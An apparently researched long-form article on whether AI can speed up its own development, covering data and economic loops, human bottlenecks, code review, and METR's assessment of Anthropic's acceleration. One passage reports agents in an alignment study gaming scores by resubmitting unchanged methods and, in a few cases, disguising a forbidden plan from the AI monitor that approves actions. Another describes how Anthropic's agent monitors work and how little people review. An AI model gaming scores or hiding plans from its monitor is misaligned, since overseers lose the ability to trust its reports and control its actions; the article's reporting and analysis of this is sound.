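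Much of the new spending goes on environments for reinforcement learning, where a model can practise far more often than it could in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in about four hours. Chess suits the method unusually well because a computer can apply the rules exactly and can always determine who won.

Mathematics and code share some of this advantage. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a model can write many problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. The next model trains on those solutions. AI research involves a lot of code, so those who expect a fast takeoff think a developer could produce most of the data for this stage without outside help.

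They expect later stages to need little outside data because AI will learn more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. Davidson infers that much better learning algorithms are possible and thinks automated researchers would probably find them quickly. An AI that had learned law, computer games and drug discovery from digital data would have a general method for learning, and might need only a small sample of human work in each new field. The teenager example is good evidence that such a method can exist, but weak evidence about how long the search for it would take or how much data the search would use.

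Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, believes that the data problem arises earlier, within AI research. People learn to design experiments, coordinate many projects and run huge computing clusters through experience. Much of their knowledge exists only in their heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even a more efficient learner would have no records from which to learn it.

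Reed considers an ambitious attempt to collect data in which every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, would wear a camera, describe their work aloud and answer the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use the data. Many such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Because the example concerns chip manufacturing, it is stronger evidence against a quick explosion in chip technology than against one in software.

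Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds environments for several frontier developers, describes a shortage of experts even in purely digital work. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. It needs specialists skilled in such attacks to design the exercises, and few are available to hire. He warns that if a company tries to build environments too quickly, "you'll just produce slop". McIntyre sells these environments, so he benefits if people believe they are hard to make, but he accepts that the limits could change.

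Cunningham and colleagues see evidence on both sides. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, some of the past progress that seems to favour a self-contained loop came from data that developers bought or collected. Developers probably cannot repeat the gain from filtering the web for better pretraining text many times. Post-training data may be easier to expand, since AI systems could help design the training environments.

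Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way," meaning that a lack of data would not hold up progress for long. Recent spending gives this some support. But if the market supplies the missing data, the developer depends on the market, so the loop can be fast without being self-contained.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Whether a task has a checkable answer also affects how the core loop interacts with the economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities enter the core feedback loop, so algorithmic progress could accelerate while broad capabilities improved much more slowly.

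For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a further term has to leave the total above one:

strength of the narrow loop + self-feedback + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and the last term is the percentage change in pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so algorithms accelerate, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency lowers pass-through by 0.3 percent. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows. These numbers are invented too, but a shortage of data about messy work could produce this pattern.

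Salvaggio sees a similar gap between checkable problems and the rest of research, and doubts that progress on the first carries over to the second. If he is right, and research depends heavily on skills that no program can check, even the acceleration in narrow capabilities would stop.

Acceleration confined to narrow skills helps a self-contained loop more than a dependent one. If the core loop exceeds one, the developer can do without the income that broader skills would bring. Otherwise it needs customers to pay for growth, and most customers do not buy faster training methods. Coding and some kinds of mathematics and engineering reduce this problem because they are valuable both inside and outside the laboratory. The developer could earn a great deal from such work and still be unable to sell much to the rest of the economy.

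Progress could also spread from narrow tasks to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. This discovery, which Davidson hopes for, would reduce the need for outside data and raise income.

### Customers and investors

AI developers' budgets still come largely from investors who expect higher revenue later, rather than from customers, although Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of most developers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also interpret Y as the budget a company can raise. Under this interpretation, a gain in capability matters for the loop if it persuades investors to provide more money, whether or not it has persuaded customers.

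Reliance on investors makes the economic feedback stronger in some periods and weaker in others. An impressive model can attract money years before it earns a profit, and a disappointing one can make investors withdraw even if current customers are satisfied. Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $30 billion. If investors stop funding it, it has to cut its spending by two thirds. If its revenue triples within a year while its spending stays constant, it no longer needs them. In practice, spending has grown along with revenue, so developers have continued to depend on investors.

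Evidence about the value of AI is mixed. In a 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than developers receive in revenue, so developers might be able to charge more. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed over 5,000 company executives, and nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That gain would be modest if it had to justify tripling spending every year.

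Anthropic's share listing, with trading due to begin on 19 November 2026, shows how much money an AI developer can raise on expectations. At the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was aiming for, selling new shares worth 5 percent of the company (a fraction chosen only for illustration) would raise $70 billion, which is comparable to the tens of billions that AI companies spend on compute in a year. Shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot demand their money back, so a developer that sold shares before its research accelerated could pay for a fairly short acceleration without raising more money from investors.

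If the loop runs for longer, the size of the economy may limit it. If AI spending began at 1 percent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would exceed world output in less than five years. Growth in output would delay this, and AI might produce some of that growth. Basil Halperin, who worked on both economic models, describes the risk as running out of GDP, because productivity may rise too slowly to support the investment.

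### Chips, power and construction

Money has to be spent on working hardware before it can add to capability. Since 2010, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Chip makers and builders have so far kept up with demand that would have seemed excessive a few years earlier. An accelerating economic loop would require them to expand even faster.

If a developer started with one gigawatt of data centres and increased its computing power 3.3-fold a year, the global rate, it would need about 36 gigawatts after three years without more efficient chips. If the average chip did 40 percent more calculations with the same electricity each year, the developer would still need about 13 gigawatts. Power companies would have to build generators and transmission lines to supply it, and AI that is good at research cannot make construction or planning approval immediate.

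Some communities refuse to host data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s estimate that American developers cancelled data centre projects worth $85 billion over three years. This figure counts cancelled projects rather than lost computing power, and a company may build elsewhere. World capacity kept growing throughout. The cancellations are therefore better evidence of rising costs and delays than of a fixed limit.

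Political decisions can also reduce the income that pays for construction. The Trump administration had largely left AI companies alone, but its response to Anthropic's Mythos models led Cunningham and colleagues to take political barriers more seriously. They point out that if progress still requires more compute, even small obstacles to releasing a model slow progress, because the developer earns less and buys fewer chips for the next model.

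### What outside inputs could limit

Supporters of a self-contained loop reply that money, data and industry have more effect on the size and length of an intelligence explosion than on whether it begins. Eth and Davidson argue that the first systems able to automate AI research could make rapid progress using the chips the developer already had. New factories would matter later, once the easiest software improvements had been made.

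The reply is convincing if the core loop's feedback strength is above one when full automation arrives. Outside inputs would then speed up and help sustain an acceleration already under way. Investors would probably fund more of these inputs, because chips and data would bring higher returns than before.

If the core loop is below one, as the 2026 calibration suggests it was, full automation can still produce a burst of progress. The new AI researchers could find many improvements in a few months, and outsiders might not be able to tell this burst from the start of an explosion. Improvements would then come more slowly, and further acceleration would have to wait for income, data and chips. Economic loops take years because customers have to adopt a model before they pay for it, and builders need time to turn the payments into data centres. Meanwhile, chips the developer had already ordered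 would keep arriving, so progress might continue to speed up for a while after investors or suppliers had stopped making new commitments.

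## Whether people remain necessary inside the laboratory

A developer with all the chips, data and money it wanted could still have to wait for its own staff. If people choose the research questions and approve the experiments, AI systems may finish everything else in minutes and then sit idle until somebody makes a decision. How much this slows research depends on how much of the work people still do, and on whether they could hand it over to AI systems.

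### How a small human share limits the whole

Lambert applied Amdahl's law to a job divided among many agents. The same law applies when AI does part of a job faster. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the research and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the total speed-up is

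1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Consider a project that once took 1,000 hours, with AI that works 100 times as fast as people:

- With *p* = 0.90, people still need 100 hours and the AI needs 9. The project takes 109 hours, so it goes about 9 times as fast as before.
- With *p* = 0.99, people need 10 hours and the AI needs 9.9. The project takes just under 20 hours, so it goes about 50 times as fast.

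In the first case, people account for 92 percent of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of the AI again would save 4.5 hours, while halving the time people take would save 50 hours. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the total speed-up above 10 in the first case or 100 in the second. The share *p* is measured by the time the work used to take, not by the number of tasks. A laboratory that automates 99 tasks out of 100 has reached only *p* = 0.5 if the last task took half of everyone's time.

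A laboratory can therefore speed up its research greatly while it still needs people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research accelerates substantially before full automation.

The ceiling on the total speed-up limits an argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. People would spend most of their time setting directions, a few percent of the work, and each would direct far more research. If setting directions used to take 5 percent of researchers' time, the same staff could direct 20 times as much work by doing nothing else. To go beyond that, the developer would have to hire more people, help them decide faster, or let AI set some of the directions.

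Anthropic says people have better research taste and judgement than AI "for now". This includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People also review code, decide which projects get computing power, and approve experiments and releases.

### Research questions without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can exercise this judgement. It gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One studied the personas that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was given before.

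The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for chips, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

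The agents' research judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

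The agents also had warnings from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

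Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that AI had written the submissions. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a bigger uncertainty about how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, open-ended judgement may take up little of a laboratory's time, but it could still limit the overall speed of research once everything else goes 100 times as fast.

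### Problems with a fixed score

AI systems do research much better when people have already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested such systems on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. They chose ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

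On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. For example, a method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 36 percent on another would score 48 percent, while one that closed 96 percent on the first and nothing on the second would score zero. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

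For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents had a large advantage because they could revise their methods after every score and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 percent, but the best automated method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

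Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents did better when a person chose their starting point. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. This is good evidence that people did not need to suggest methods. However, all the agents had read a survey of published research, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. In a single trial, leaving out the survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. The agents relied on earlier human research, but a developer could keep using that research after it no longer employed any human researchers.

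One of the experiments came close to recursive self-improvement, because a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to correct an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 percent. But people had chosen the ten failures and the audit that measured them, and Sonnet 5 worked on only this part of training.

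Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best of them. An earlier Anthropic project on supervising strong models with weaker ones divided the work similarly, with people choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. Two researchers closed 23 percent of a performance gap in about a week, and AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

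A fixed score also gives agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that had to approve it. Research can also mislead when no agent cheats. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research may look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. In that case, keeping people as judges of the results would slow the research without making its conclusions reliable.

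### What the developers report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much their own research still depends on people. They produced these figures themselves from records that outsiders cannot see. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to its employees'.

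Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Little or nothing, up to limited help | Most of the task | Under 10% |
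| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution | Nothing | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and notes that its own models made the ratings. The index does not record how long people spend on their part, so work may be rated AL4 whether a supervisor glances at the result or spends a day checking it. The 26 percent is therefore not the *p* in Amdahl's law, and it could double without making the research much faster if supervision took up most of the time.

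Anthropic has also tested Claude's research decisions. It collected 129 moments from working sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. The difference between the two models is more informative because both faced the same moments, but it depends on Claude being a good judge.

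OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A high success rate on long tasks can therefore reflect a great deal of human help.

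OpenAI's figures for short tasks show how difficult it would be to remove this help. Naam cites a success rate of 86 percent for tasks shorter than 15 minutes. If each task succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, a model would complete ten in a row about 22 percent of the time and 32 in a row, roughly a day's work, less than 1 percent of the time. The odds are better in real projects because a model can notice and correct mistakes, and because failures probably cluster in the harder tasks. Still, a project with hundreds of short tasks may depend on a person who rescues one in seven.

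### Reviewing more work than people can read

When AI produces work faster, people have more to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a constraint at Anthropic, which the company called an example of Amdahl's law. If people had to read every line, the time they needed would grow with the AI's output rather than stay constant.

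He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how a mid-sized software company dealt with this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

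Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are unsure of the exact size of the effect because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

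The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company did not let the unreviewed work pile up:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
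| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

People reviewed more code in total, but a smaller share of it carefully. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But many defects don't lead to reversals, such as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. An AI laboratory might also be less able to tolerate mistakes, because an error in a training run can cost far more than a bug in customer-support software.

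Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code before adopting it. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

People oversee Anthropic's agents even less closely. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually taking seconds, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which people see about 50. At this scale, people cannot delay the ordinary work because they never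 look at it. They design the checks and handle the rare cases that the checks pass on to them.

### Steps people must do and steps they choose to keep

Those who expect a self-contained loop can reply that many of the remaining human steps exist because people used to do the work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) makes this argument about academic papers. Reviewers treated a long, well-written manuscript as a sign of months of careful effort, which was reasonable when writing took a lot of time. AI can now produce such text on demand, so Kostakos wants reviewers to ignore most of the writing. Kostakos expects AI to eventually write and review the papers, and recommends planning for this now. A laboratory could similarly stop reading code line by line and check only how it behaves, or ask people to approve a month's research plan instead of each experiment in it.

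Trials with academic papers suggest that AI can do part of a reviewer's job. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews in the 2026 round of the AI conference AAAI. Of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 percent thought the AI reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals with the help of 45 scientists. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and no person had, 81.8 percent were correct.

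The Nature study also found that AI reviewers often repeat one another's criticisms, a weakness that improving each reviewer might not remove. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but a panel of three AIs matched only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. A laboratory that used copies of one model for both research and review would have a similar problem, because an error common to all the copies could pass every check.

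Redesigning a step does not show that people were unnecessary in it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *can* automate from research that a company *has* automated. People are necessary in a step if the research gets worse when AI does it. If AI could do it equally well, people may still do it by choice, because the company, its managers or a regulator wants a person to decide.

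By this test, people still had to choose open-ended questions and recognise failed approaches in 2026, as the rejected papers show. Final approval is mostly a choice, though a company may have good reason to keep it as a safeguard. A laboratory that abolished it would take more risks, but its experiments would run just as well. Allocating computing power involves both necessity and choice, since a manager needs research judgement to pick the best project and also holds authority over an expensive resource. Code review was partly a choice at the software company, which allowed nearly a third of its changes through without human review.

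How far a developer can speed up at short notice depends partly on whether people do the remaining work because the company prefers it or because AI can't yet do it as well. Suppose people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the people's share is approvals that the company has chosen to keep, and the other half is judgements that people still make better than AI. By handing the approvals to AI, the company could raise its total speed-up from about 9 times to about 17 without a more capable model. The judgements would limit the speed-up to 20 times until AI could make them as well as people do.

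Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could supply the signal to train AI agents by reinforcement learning, as a test program does for code. Their AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the human experts agreed with the verdict. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

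## How much AI has sped up its own development so far

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team thought AI probably caused most of the increase.

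### What METR examined

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. The team did the work of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the material it saw, which included:

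- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of progress in algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning
- figures for training compute and staff numbers
- polls of employees, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

The team also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

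A clear acceleration would normally have surprised METR. Given diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute, an acceleration would probably require some other input, perhaps AI labour, to grow remarkably fast.

### How much faster the scores rose

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

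| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

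The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method, while the wider range shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of method. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost all the alternative analyses still gave a figure of around two, so the low end of the range is unusual.

In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it added data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. thezvi observes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The internal models make that harder to believe because their scores continue the steeper trend.

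Rodriguez reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. If it was catching up, part of the acceleration may have come from methods that other companies had already found. That would fit Hanson's picture of firms learning from one another better than it would fit a loop inside one firm. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

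### How much of the increase came from AI

Anthropic's training compute grew throughout this period, but METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, with substantial uncertainty, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration.

On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and without AI's additional help it would be improving them only about 1.2 times as fast. AI already gave researchers some help before October 2025, so its total contribution could be larger.

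METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also points to AI, since the scores began to rise faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that they found promising directions by giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which worked. Neither the timing nor the researchers' accounts are strong evidence alone, because several things changed at Anthropic in the same months and people can misjudge why their work is going well.

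The employee polls gave much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this is because employees answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

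Under Amdahl's law, both figures could be roughly right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 percent of their work and no faster at the rest, they would do the work as a whole about twice as fast. Employees may also have overestimated their gains, or spent the saved time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might soon change. The acceleration is therefore evidence of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense.

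### What the result means for the two views

The loop METR measured still included people, outside money and a growing supply of compute. The findings are evidence about how strong the loop is, but METR did not directly test whether it could run without those inputs.

They are evidence against the idea that friction would cancel out most of what AI adds to research. Lambert expected losses at every stage, and there may well be many, but enough of the gain seems to have survived to speed up progress at a large developer. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which suggests that the loop has been getting stronger.

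The same findings do not settle whether the loop could be self-contained. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, with 5 from growing training compute and 5 from everything else. If they now gain 19 and compute still adds 5, everything else must add 14, nearly three times as much as before. If training compute then stopped growing, the pace could still be as high as 14 points a year, above the old total of 10. But it would be lower if the other improvements relied on a growing supply of chips for experiments, or worked only in larger training runs.

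In its full analysis, METR estimated how much compute, data and algorithms had each contributed to the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about this.

The doubling could also be a single step, after which progress would continue at the new speed. Rodriguez describes a more dramatic possibility in which the pace keeps doubling, so that two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but a year of scores from a few models is a short record for projecting several more doublings.

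METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no convincing evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

This finding gives some support to the idea of a self-contained loop, since a severe shortage of experiments would have counted against it. But Anthropic was still buying chips and data, and a company that can buy more may avoid a bottleneck that would soon slow a company with a fixed supply. The finding suggests a slowdown in 2027 is less likely if purchases continue, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they stopped.

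### Disputes over the estimate

Toby Ord thinks the benchmark scores show a smaller acceleration. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If about a quarter of the past year's gain was such a jump, the remaining progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about compute does not fully rule this out, because compute can grow steadily on average while the amount used to train each model rises in large steps. If Ord is right, chips from outside suppliers would also account for more of the recent gains.

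The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

Salvaggio objects that benchmarks only cover problems that can go on a test, and that METR does not describe the tests behind its estimate. METR accepts part of this criticism. The reasons it gives for why it might have overestimated the acceleration include the index's focus on checkable tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index could also underestimate the acceleration. For example, AI's scores in mathematics have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve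 famous open problems.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds newer data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, to his case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that the company's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's earlier measurements had predicted.

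Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same kind of detail. His figures, like the OpenAI data he cited in September, concern what AI can finish by itself. They are therefore stronger evidence against an early end to human involvement than against a doubling of Anthropic's pace.

METR's report nevertheless changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. He now says he was seriously wrong and considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than before. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Both forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing, which METR considers a significant risk but has not observed.

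### The redactions and the share listing

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

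Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's report the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

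The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, so Anthropic had a financial interest in the result. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although Salvaggio's description of the report as "commissioned by Anthropic" could suggest that Anthropic paid for it. Anthropic's influence came from controlling which evidence METR saw and which parts of it the public could read. The 80 percent figure therefore warrants particular caution, since outsiders can see very little of the reasoning behind it.

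### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic published several assessments of its own before and after METR's report.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's document | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than 2 times |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
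| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the company's threshold |
| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | The company had met the threshold, based on what it expects |

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing this. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year.

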